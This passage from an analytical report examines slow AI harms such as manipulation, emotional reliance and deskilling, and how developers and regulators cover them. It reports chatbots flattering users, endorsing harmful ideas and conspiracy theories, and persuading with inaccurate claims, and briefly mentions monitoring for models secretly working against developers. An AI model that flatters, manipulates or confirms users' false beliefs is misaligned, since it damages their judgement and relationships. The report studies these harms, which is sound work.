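| Speed | The harm could develop faster than people can respond | A slow harm lacks this feature but can still qualify |
| Reversibility | The harm would be very difficult or impossible to undo | A slow harm that becomes permanent has this feature |
| Compounding | The harm could trigger other systemic risks or a chain reaction | A loss of trust that weakens the response to a pandemic would fit, but many small contributions to one harm might not |

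The Code is therefore more open to slow harms than OpenAI and Meta's timing condition, because a harm can qualify even if it is both slow and repairable. The Code's requirement that a risk be specific to advanced capabilities may exclude more slow harms. For example, accountants could lose a skill by relying on software that was at the frontier three years ago, and a regulator would find it hard to classify that loss as a risk of the newest models.

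Signatories must define measurable risk tiers for each of the four named risks, and they may proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the developer if it refuses.

### OpenAI's exploratory category

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company meets the Code and California's law. It covers the same four risks as the Code. For weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, OpenAI estimates how severe and how likely the harm is and describes three tiers of model capability, but it does neither for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" because the field is so new, and argues that monitoring after release may address many manipulation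 risks better than evaluating a model beforehand.

This is a reasonable argument about influence operations. A propagandist needs accounts, an audience and a steady supply of posts, which investigators can look for after a model is released but a model test would not reveal. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists one such investigation, an October 2026 report on disrupting "false front" operations that used AI.

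The argument is weaker for a chatbot that gradually changes its own user's views, because there is no campaign or culprit to find. OpenAI's definition of manipulation also covers only the distortion of behaviour, while the Code includes beliefs, and the examples it gives are all deliberate campaigns. A person who adopted a conspiracy theory over a year of private conversations would fit those examples poorly.

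OpenAI promises not to release a model if the risk that remains after safeguards is unacceptable. It decides this by reviewing the tiers for each category of risk. Since manipulation has no tiers, outsiders cannot tell how manipulative a model would have to be before OpenAI held it back. The omission is also hard to reconcile with the Code's requirement for measurable tiers.

OpenAI's rules for reassessing released models could also miss slow harms. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the risk report for its most capable models, but it considers an update unnecessary if their capabilities have not materially changed. A slow harm can grow while a model stays exactly the same, because people keep using it. OpenAI does promise an update if it has reasonable grounds to think its original justification no longer holds, such as a change in how people use the model. That promise would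 help with a slow harm only if somebody were studying the users.

### What the four developers cover

Google DeepMind treats manipulation as a risk that can affect a release. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways reasonably expected to cause severe harm. The company tested Gemini 3 Pro before releasing it in November 2025 and concluded that it had not reached the threshold.

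*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's research method. About 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India discussed public policy, finance or health with a model. When researchers told the model to manipulate people, it could change what some of them believed and did. The effects differed between topics and countries. The number of manipulative tactics in a conversation did not reliably predict how well they worked, so a developer cannot measure the danger just by counting them.

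These studies weaken OpenAI's case for relying on monitoring, because they show that a company can measure at least some manipulation before release. They do not measure how talking to the same assistant for several years affects a person.

Meta has no general category for manipulation, but it treats large-scale fraud as a cyber risk. In one of its threat scenarios, AI chooses the victims, wins their trust in long conversations and moves the stolen money. The total damage comes from many separate thefts, so Meta's threshold covers harm that accumulates across victims. California's "single incident" definition might exclude the same losses.

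Meta also describes how people could gradually lose the ability to oversee AI. They might rely on AI for supervision for so long that they lose the skills to step in when a system fails. Meta considers this a potentially catastrophic risk that deserves investigation now, but says that methods for evaluating it are too immature to set a threshold. It expects to need new kinds of monitoring, including of how AI is used inside the company.

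Anthropic's thresholds cover dangers such as weapons and automated AI research, but none of the gradual harms in dispute. In the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said that nobody yet understood persuasion well enough for the company to make commitments about it. Anthropic has since signed the EU Code, so it has to assess harmful manipulation in Europe whatever its own policy covers.

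The table compares the developers' published safeguards. It adds emotional reliance on chatbots, which overlaps with manipulation but can develop without anyone intending it.

| Gradual harm | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Named as a systemic risk, with no tiers; monitoring after release | No threshold in its own policy; must assess the risk under the EU Code | Capability threshold, tested before release | No general threshold; large-scale fraud counts as a cyber risk |
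| Emotional reliance | Routine test before release, outside the Preparedness Framework | No threshold; research on users' conversations | No threshold in its safety framework | No threshold in its safety framework |
| Epistemic erosion | Covered only where it results from deliberate manipulation | No threshold | Covered only where it results from manipulation | No threshold |
| Deskilling | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | Listed for research, but only for the skills needed to oversee AI |
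| Gradual disempowerment | No threshold; helping users make their own decisions is a stated value | No threshold; research on conversations that may weaken users' judgement | No threshold | Gradual loss of human oversight listed for research |

### Studying people who use chatbots

OpenAI's test for emotional reliance shows that a developer can make testing for a slow harm part of its release process. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations* (2025), the company estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was roughly 1.2 million people. OpenAI then added emotional reliance to the routine safety tests for future models. In a test on difficult conversations of this kind, 97% of an updated GPT-5's replies met OpenAI's standards, compared with 50% of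 the previous version's.

The test scores replies and does not measure their effects on the people who receive them. Suppose 3% of replies also fell short in ordinary use, although the real figure is probably lower because OpenAI chose hard cases for the test. Someone who sought emotional support from ChatGPT ten times a week, and received one important reply each time, would get about 16 poor replies a year. The test cannot show whether these would do any lasting harm, or whether a person could become dependent on replies that all met the standard.

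In Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used AI to search about 1.5 million real conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. They found severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality in about one in 1,300 conversations. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and users tended to rate them more favourably than others. A company that relied on user ratings could therefore mistake a growing harm for an improvement.

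This is the kind of monitoring the middle position requires, but it measured conversations rather than lasting changes in the people who had them. Finding a trend also does not oblige the company to respond, because there is no set limit on how common such conversations may become.

Governments can study the public without relying on companies' data. The UK government's AI Security Institute examines persuasion and emotional dependence as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes a survey of about 2,000 British adults, a third of whom had used AI for emotional support or social interaction during the previous year. About 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The institute also studied an online forum for users of AI companions. When the service failed, posts increased sharply, and some users described anxiety and disturbed sleep.

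An annual survey could show whether dependence was growing. But the institute is not a regulator and cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI could give slow harms a larger role when it replaces its Preparedness Framework. It announced the rewrite on 18 August 2026, as its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It plans to involve outside organisations.

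OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version. Its safety posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026 do not include one. On 5 November it was still using the "Critical" rating, which it gave to a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* mentions that the company is also working on a framework for documenting the safety of training runs, which may become part of the new version.

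The changes announced so far concern fast harms. Constantin describes a new monitoring system that checks a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of anything worrying. OpenAI is evidently willing to use a lot of computing power for monitoring, since the system adds about 20% to what a model needs. But an alarm designed to work within minutes would not detect a change in people that takes years.

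OpenAI pays more attention to human agency in its Model Spec, the published guidelines for how its models should behave. One of the spec's five core values is now to help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully meet the new guidelines, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. A model that encouraged people to think for themselves might well reduce dependence, but this core value does not set a level of dependence at which OpenAI would delay a release.

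OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have also proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities, as reported in People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They want people to "remain in control of the future", a concern close to that of Kulveit and colleagues. To set the limits, Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. The first limit would prioritise how well people can monitor a model's behaviour. Because these measurements describe models, they would not show whether people were losing influence over their employers or governments, even if every model stayed within the limits.

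The rewrite could still add a gradual harm, but nothing OpenAI has announced suggests that it will.

### Resilience instead of control over models

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader case for safeguards outside the model. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will transform society over decades, much as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology even after it works well. They recommend resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to prevent harm, limit it and recover from it. They prefer this to restricting who can build or use powerful models.

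Their main argument is that whether a request is harmful often depends on information the model does not have. A request for a persuasive marketing email can look the same whether the sender runs a shop or a phishing scam. An email provider can see where the message came from, how many people received it and where its links lead, so it is better placed to stop the scam. Its defences also work whichever model wrote the email. By contrast, if safety depends on a few companies keeping control of powerful models, one leak or mistake could defeat it.

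Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI develops like earlier technologies, inequality, the loss of trust and the decline of democracy will matter more than sudden AI catastrophes. They agree with the critics about which harms deserve attention, but share the developers' doubt that controlling models is the way to deal with them. The policies they propose include protecting the press and workers, funding research on risks, requiring companies to be more transparent, and collecting incident reports.

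The argument relies on people having time to adapt. Hospitals and courts may take years to adopt AI, but a person can start confiding in a chatbot in a few minutes. The British survey found that, three years after ChatGPT appeared, a third of adults had used AI for emotional or social purposes. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that counting users can exaggerate adoption because many people use AI only occasionally, and in the survey only 4% used it for these purposes every day. Even so, private habits may change faster than the institutions that are supposed to respond.

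Kulveit and colleagues' argument poses a deeper problem, which is that gradual disempowerment could weaken the institutions resilience depends on, such as courts, newspapers and trade unions. This is a reason to build resilience early and not to assume it will still be there when people need it.

Someone also has to be responsible for building resilience. A company that must test a model for bioweapons risks before release has a deadline and a strong reason to pay for the test. Everyone benefits from a more resilient society, but many of the measures that would create one are not required of anyone in the same way.

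### Who can stop a release

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and the model sometimes endorsed users' harmful ideas. Some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery, and its other results, including those from a trial with users, looked good. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), it said it would in future block a release over behaviour problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if it could not measure them perfectly.

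Supporters of the middle position can say monitoring worked and the company quickly repaired the damage. But users could see the flattery in single replies. Nobody would have noticed within days if the update had instead made people slightly more dependent each month. The episode also shows that a developer can make a harm grounds for delay even if it can only measure that harm imperfectly.

Safeguards outside the safety frameworks can therefore stop a release, though the company usually decides whether they do. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leaders can reject, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to release a frontier model. Meta reviews the risks of every new launch and may consider matters outside its framework, so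 a gradual harm could delay a product there too, but the framework gives no criterion for when it should.

It can be hard for outsiders to tell even who does this work. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

Independent evaluators have begun to work inside OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. Apollo will send a team of six for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they have less access than Altman had promised. OpenAI says the first assessments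 will focus on models during training and internal use, which is before the public can come to depend on them.

Of the outside bodies, the European Commission has the clearest power to intervene on manipulation. It could object that OpenAI has no tiers for the risk, or ask for evidence that monitoring works. The middle position is fairly strong on manipulation because one developer tests for it before release, others monitor for it, and a regulator can demand more. The position is weaker on emotional reliance, where OpenAI runs a test it designed itself and the British institute can only report what it finds.

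Existing safeguards only partly cover epistemic erosion. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess risks to public debate, and the Code covers strategic manipulation. Neither clearly applies if nobody is trying to deceive people but they stop checking facts because they trust their assistants. Meta's research list covers one part of gradual disempowerment, the loss of human oversight of AI systems, but not workers' loss of bargaining power or citizens' loss of influence over the state.

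Deskilling has the weakest protection. None of the four developers has a threshold for it, it is not among the Code's named risks, and OpenAI's evaluators are assigned to other work. Universities, employers and professional bodies are responsible for people's skills, but they may not know which tasks people have handed over to AI. Developers can see what people ask their models to do, but not whether those people could still do it themselves.

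## Whether AI influence on beliefs accumulates

A chatbot could gradually change what people believe through thousands of ordinary conversations. This would be a cumulative harm only if the effects of those conversations add up. The effects might fade before the next conversation, or friends, news reports and other chatbots might counteract them. Researchers have measured the effect of a single conversation well, but know much less about the effects of months of use.

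### What one conversation can do

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants discussed a political issue for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. Before and after the conversation, they rated their agreement with a statement about the issue from 0 to 100. On average across the versions tested, agreement rose by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking with GPT-4o shifted opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written.

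The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. A model told to use facts and evidence was 27% more persuasive than one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Personal details about the user added less than one point. This is some evidence against the worry that an assistant with a memory will become steadily better at persuading its user. But the models had only the person's opinion, a short explanation of it and, in some versions, facts such as age and party, whereas an assistant could gather far more in a year.

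In a later set of experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. They recruited 6,923 people to talk with an AI model or a person, without telling them which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political subject did, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

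The AI models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They wrote about 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the models to a person's length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

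AI can also affect what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by some of the same researchers, reports that brief conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. The conversations that changed attitudes most did not change behaviour most, so a researcher cannot predict one effect from the other. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Lin and colleagues as evidence that AI can shift voters' preferences.

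### How much of the effect remains

Several research teams contacted their participants again to see whether the change had lasted. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), 5,198 people talked with a chatbot that argued for immigration, watched a video of a human advocate or joined a comparison group. The chatbot and the video had similar effects on opinions about immigration policy, both immediately and five weeks later.

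| Experiment | Immediate effect | Time until follow-up | Effect at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025: political conversations with GPT-4o | The full effect of one conversation | One month | 36% to 42% of the immediate effect |
| *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks*: video about immigration | 0.349 points on the study's own scale | Five weeks | 0.196 points, or 56%; the chatbot's effect was statistically indistinguishable |
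| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026: political conversations with AI | 12.9 points | Five to ten months | 1.9 points, or about 14% |
| Same study: political conversations with people | 7.3 points | Five to ten months | 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero |
| Same study: AI asks for donations to charity | 21 pence more from a £1 bonus | About four and a half months | No detectable effect on a new donation |

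Most of the effect of one conversation therefore disappears within months, which is reassuring about isolated attempts at persuasion. In the longest follow-up, the remaining effect of AI could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points, and the researchers had not preregistered this part of the study. About two-thirds of the participants in the political experiments answered the second survey.

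The effect may not fade at a steady rate. If 40% of it survived each month, about 0.01% would be left after ten months, far less than the 14% that Hackenburg and colleagues found. The 40% figure comes from a different experiment with different models, which may explain the gap. It may also be that most of the effect fades quickly and a small part lasts.

How quickly an effect fades may also depend on how much thinking the person does. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people either talked with an AI about a view they shared or used AI to help argue for a view they opposed. The researchers found hints that people who built the opposing argument themselves gained more understanding of the other side later on, and that this gain lasted longer. About a third of participants dropped out between sessions, so this is only a lead for further research.

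It matters less that an effect fades if people act before it does. The donors in the charity experiment were no more generous months later, but they had already given the money. Likewise, someone might vote the day after a persuasive conversation, then return to their old opinion within a few months. A campaign could use AI to sway votes this way even if the effects didn't accumulate.

### A simple model of repeated conversations

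Suppose each conversation shifts a person's opinion by *s* points, and a fraction *r* of the total shift survives until the next conversation. After two conversations the total is *s* + *rs*, and after three it is *s* + *rs* + *r*²*s*. After many conversations, it tends towards

*s* / (1 − *r*)

If each conversation adds one point and half of the accumulated shift survives until the next, the total tends towards 2 points. If 90% survives, the total tends towards 10 but takes longer to build up. It reaches 90% of its limit after four conversations when half survives, and after 22 when 90% survives.

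More of an effect survives between daily conversations with the chatbot than between monthly ones, because the person has less time to forget. The table assumes that an effect fades at a constant rate and that 40% of it remains after a month, roughly as in the GPT-4o follow-up.

| Frequency of conversations | Fraction that survives until the next | Eventual total if each adds one point |
|---|---|---|
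| Once a month | 0.40 | 1.7 points |
| Four times a month | 0.80 | 4.9 points |
| 30 times a month | 0.97 | 33 points |

An effect that mostly disappears within a month can therefore still build up in a daily user. The 33-point total is unrealistic for ordinary use, since few people have a political argument with a chatbot every day. But if a slight slant in a chatbot's everyday answers shifted opinion by 0.05 points a day, about half a percent of the average effect in the 2025 experiments, the total would still approach 1.7 points.

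In the model, the hundredth conversation is as persuasive as the first. If AI persuades people by giving them new information, its effect on one issue should shrink as it runs out of new things to tell them. But Li and colleagues point out that repeating an answer can make it seem more credible. They also note that a later reply can correct an earlier mistake, which would reduce the total effect.

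The model assumes steady fading, which could make it too optimistic. If every conversation left a permanent effect of 1.9 points, the amount remaining at the longest follow-up, twelve conversations about the same issue would leave almost 23 points. This is an extreme assumption, because nobody knows whether the remaining effect is permanent or whether repeated conversations add to it. Hackenburg and colleagues name repeated conversations as a question for future research.

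Competing messages would reduce the total. If a share *p* of messages pushes a person one way and the rest push equally hard in the opposite direction, the average shift tends towards

*s* × (2*p* − 1) / (1 − *r*)

If each message shifts a person's belief by one point, 90% of the accumulated shift survives to the next message, and 60% of messages favor one side, the limit is 2 points, compared with 10 if every message favors the same side. If the messages are evenly balanced, the average shift is zero, and a survey that reported only the average would show no change. Individuals would still move, because chance would give some of them more messages from one side. A typical person would end up about 2.3 points from where they started.

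### Experiments with repeated use

Experiments lasting several weeks can test whether effects grow in practice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,364 American adults. The researchers assigned each person to a sycophantic chatbot that habitually affirmed what users thought, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal problems. The researchers chose situations in which approval could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

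People usually preferred to take personal problems to friends and family. By the end of the study, those with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice. On a seven-point scale, the gap between their preference for friends and family and their preference for the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Both differences were about a fifth of a standard deviation, which researchers usually consider small.

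The evidence that these effects accumulated is mixed. The change in where people would seek advice appeared early and persisted, so it did not clearly grow with each week of use. People's feeling that the chatbot understood them did grow, and it grew faster with the sycophantic version, even though the chatbot began every conversation with no memory of earlier ones. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether the effects would intensify or level off over months or years.

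Many of the expected harms did not appear. People with the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain of their opinions than the neutral group, and no less willing to accept that they might be wrong. They spent as much time with other people and felt equally understood by them. These results count against a rapid loss of judgement or withdrawal from others. They do not exclude smaller effects, because a trial with roughly 340 people in each group can reliably detect only differences of about a fifth of a standard deviation or more.

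*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial on loneliness and dependence. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

The differences between these conditions were small. In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, people who used voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who used text for the same amount of time. People who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent. No coefficient for these comparisons was larger than 0.11, on scales that ran up to four or five points.

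Another reason to be cautious about these comparisons is that the researchers adjusted their results for time spent with the chatbot. The assigned version affected that time, with voice users spending more, so the adjustment could hide part of the version's effect or distort it. The trial is therefore weak evidence that one type of chatbot was better or worse for people than another.

The amount of use was more clearly associated with harm. People who spent more time with the chatbot finished the study lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for their initial scores. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. Heavy use might have made them lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier for other reasons might have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether daily use was better or worse than none.

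*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing repeated argument. Each of 770 Italian adults had four weekly conversations with the same model about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. After each one, they rated how much their opinion had changed and how firmly they still held their original view. The team has published the conversations and ratings for other researchers to analyse.

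These data could show whether people report less change by the fourth week, but they are less suited to measuring the total effect. The study had no group that talked about something else, and people may misjudge how much they have changed. Only 29% of those who registered are in the final data, and people willing to finish four debates with a chatbot may differ from everyone else. The researchers asked the models to point out fallacies and keep to the subject, but did not ask them to argue for a particular position.

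### Signs of influence in real conversations

In experiments, researchers tell people when to talk to an AI and often what to talk about. Sharma and colleagues instead studied conversations that people had chosen to have with Claude, looking for signs of distorted beliefs, values or actions. Their main sample covered one week in December 2025.

They found severe potential to distort beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

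The researchers also looked for actual harm, not just the potential for it, by checking for signs that a person had adopted a false belief or regretted an action. They found evidence of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users had ended relationships or sent angry messages because of a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed, and most of them still believed it. The true rates are probably higher, because people who recognise a mistake may never return to tell the chatbot.

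In most groups of conversations with a potential for distorted beliefs, the problem got worse as the conversation continued. Typically, a user sought confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user added to the story. The problem more often stayed at the same level when people asked for moral verdicts or instructions. Sharma and colleagues did not follow users from one conversation to the next, so they could not tell whether the false beliefs faded or grew over time.

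They found the upward trend, including a sharp increase around June 2025, in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion also rose within the subjects where problems were most common, so a shift towards those subjects cannot explain the whole increase.

This increase does not show that individual users became more dependent. It roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models but took place over several months. People may have become more willing to discuss personal problems with AI. Users may also have submitted fewer ratings about simple errors as the models made fewer of them, which would have made personal conversations a larger share of the sample. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the trend to any one cause.

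They also describe how harm can accumulate even if beliefs fade. Someone who ends a friendship because of a false belief will still be without that friend after the belief has gone, and their later choices will depend on circumstances the mistake created. None of the follow-up surveys of political opinion would detect this, since they measured only what people thought.

### From individual users to a population

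AI's effect on public opinion depends largely on who talks to chatbots about politics and how often, so even a precise estimate of how one conversation affects a volunteer would not reveal it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the amount of exposure usually varies far more than the persuasiveness of each message, so it can matter more to mass persuasion. They paid their participants, who typically talked for 14 minutes. Few people may choose to argue about politics with a chatbot for that long.

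People also choose which kind of AI they use. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three chatbots, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. A trial that assigns chatbots at random removes this choice to isolate cause and effect. Real users could therefore receive more affirmation than trial participants, particularly if those who enjoy it most also talk most often.

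Sycophancy could worsen disagreement in a society without changing its average opinion, because a chatbot that agrees with everyone may push people on the left further left and people on the right further right. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a single conversation with sycophantic AI can make political views more extreme, though they did not test this themselves.

A chatbot with a political slant would push its users in the same direction, so its effects would not cancel out as more people used it. Hundreds of millions of people already use general-purpose chatbots each week. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) examined how language models' own political leanings influenced American voters choosing between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. A company might also introduce a slant deliberately. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI developers could gain power by deciding which positions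 their models will argue for.

Rival chatbots with opposite slants could offset one another, but only for people who use both or hear from those who do. If each group kept to the chatbot it agreed with, the effect would be closer to that of sycophancy, reinforcing what people already believed. Friends, newspapers and political campaigns would also compete for influence. In experiments, a participant hears the AI's case without an immediate reply from the other side, so the measured effect may be larger than it would be in a contested election.

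A small common slant would be very hard to detect. In the earlier example, daily shifts of 0.05 points add up to a total that approaches 1.7 points, but reaches only about 0.8 points after three weeks. If people's answers had a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers would need about 10,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that three-week effect. The three-week trial of sycophantic AI had about a thirtieth as many people per group.

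Fading matters to the dispute over slow harms because it affects whether they can be reversed. In the same example, if the developer removed the slant and 40% of the effect survived each month, the shift of 1.7 points would fall to about 0.7 points after one month and 0.1 after three. The harm would be largely reversible, except for votes and other actions people had already taken. But if part of each shift never fades, removing the slant would stop further harm without restoring people's earlier opinions. The ten-month follow-up is compatible with either possibility.

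## When the loss of human skill becomes hard to reverse

A changed opinion may revert once the influence stops, but a lost skill returns only if somebody practises or learns it. The chance of recovery therefore depends on who still has the skill. AI can weaken human skill in three ways.

| What happens | What remains | What recovery takes |
|---|---|---|
| A trained person gets out of practice | Most of the person's knowledge, and skilled colleagues | Practice, often no more than a refresher |
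| A learner never acquires the skill | Teachers and courses | The full training, perhaps at an age when the person has less time for it |
| An institution loses the people who could teach the skill | Documents, equipment and finished products | Working out again what the experts knew, before training can begin |

Recovery gets harder from one row to the next because it depends on people who already have the skill, and fewer of them remain.

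People could probably relearn almost any skill given enough time and money. The loss is practically irreversible if an institution needs the skill sooner than it can rebuild it, or can't afford to rebuild it. Suppose a hospital's doctors would need three months of practice to work safely without AI. The hospital could cope if its supplier gave a year's notice before withdrawing the system, but not if the system failed overnight. OpenAI and Meta ask whether a harm has a feasible remedy, which for a lost skill depends on whether the institution has enough time and money to rebuild it.

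### Trained people who get out of practice

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for polyps in the bowel. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected polyps on the screen as the doctor works. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether doctors who used such a system became worse at finding adenomas without it.

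Four Polish clinics began using AI in colonoscopies at the end of 2021, on some days but not others. Researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The researchers still found a fall after adjusting for differences in patients' age and sex.

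Other conditions changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and carried out nearly twice as many examinations as before. The doctors may have spent less time on each examination, but the researchers had no record of this. The clinics with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which may partly reflect a return to normal after an unusually good few months.

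Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved alone before it was introduced, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. In randomised trials, AI typically raises detection by about 8 percentage points. The doctors may have become so much less vigilant that AI could not make up for it, but the later patients may also just have had fewer adenomas, which would explain part of the fall in detection without any loss of skill.

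*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of AI. The trial covered 5,013 examinations and counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

| Doctors | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI, on alternate days | After giving up AI |
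|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | Not measured |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | Not measured | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | Not measured | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group performed significantly worse after giving up AI than before using it. The results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall to about 23%, so the trial cannot rule out a moderate loss. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That is plausible, but nobody has measured a decline and then a recovery in the same doctors, and the Norwegian doctors may never have lost any skill.

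The evidence from medicine is thin. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues. Detection without AI did not decline in that study, but growing experience over the three years could have hidden a loss of skill.

Airline pilots have long worked with automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that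 an instrument had failed, so a test of hand-flying alone would have missed most of the problem.

In *The relationship between manual handling performance and recent flying experience in air transport pilots*, Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) linked how pilots handled the controls to how much they had flown very recently. This is consistent with regular practice maintaining the skill, though the study did not test how much retraining restores. Airlines can offer such practice because they already have simulators, instructors and regular checks. A profession without them might find the same decline much harder to reverse.

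### Learners who never acquire the skill

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. During maths practice, some students could use an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Others had a tutoring version, designed with help from teachers, that gave hints instead of answers. A third group had only their notes and textbook.

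Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. On a later test without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI. The tutor largely prevented this harm, but The Hechinger Report points out that students who used it did no better on the test than those who had practised alone.

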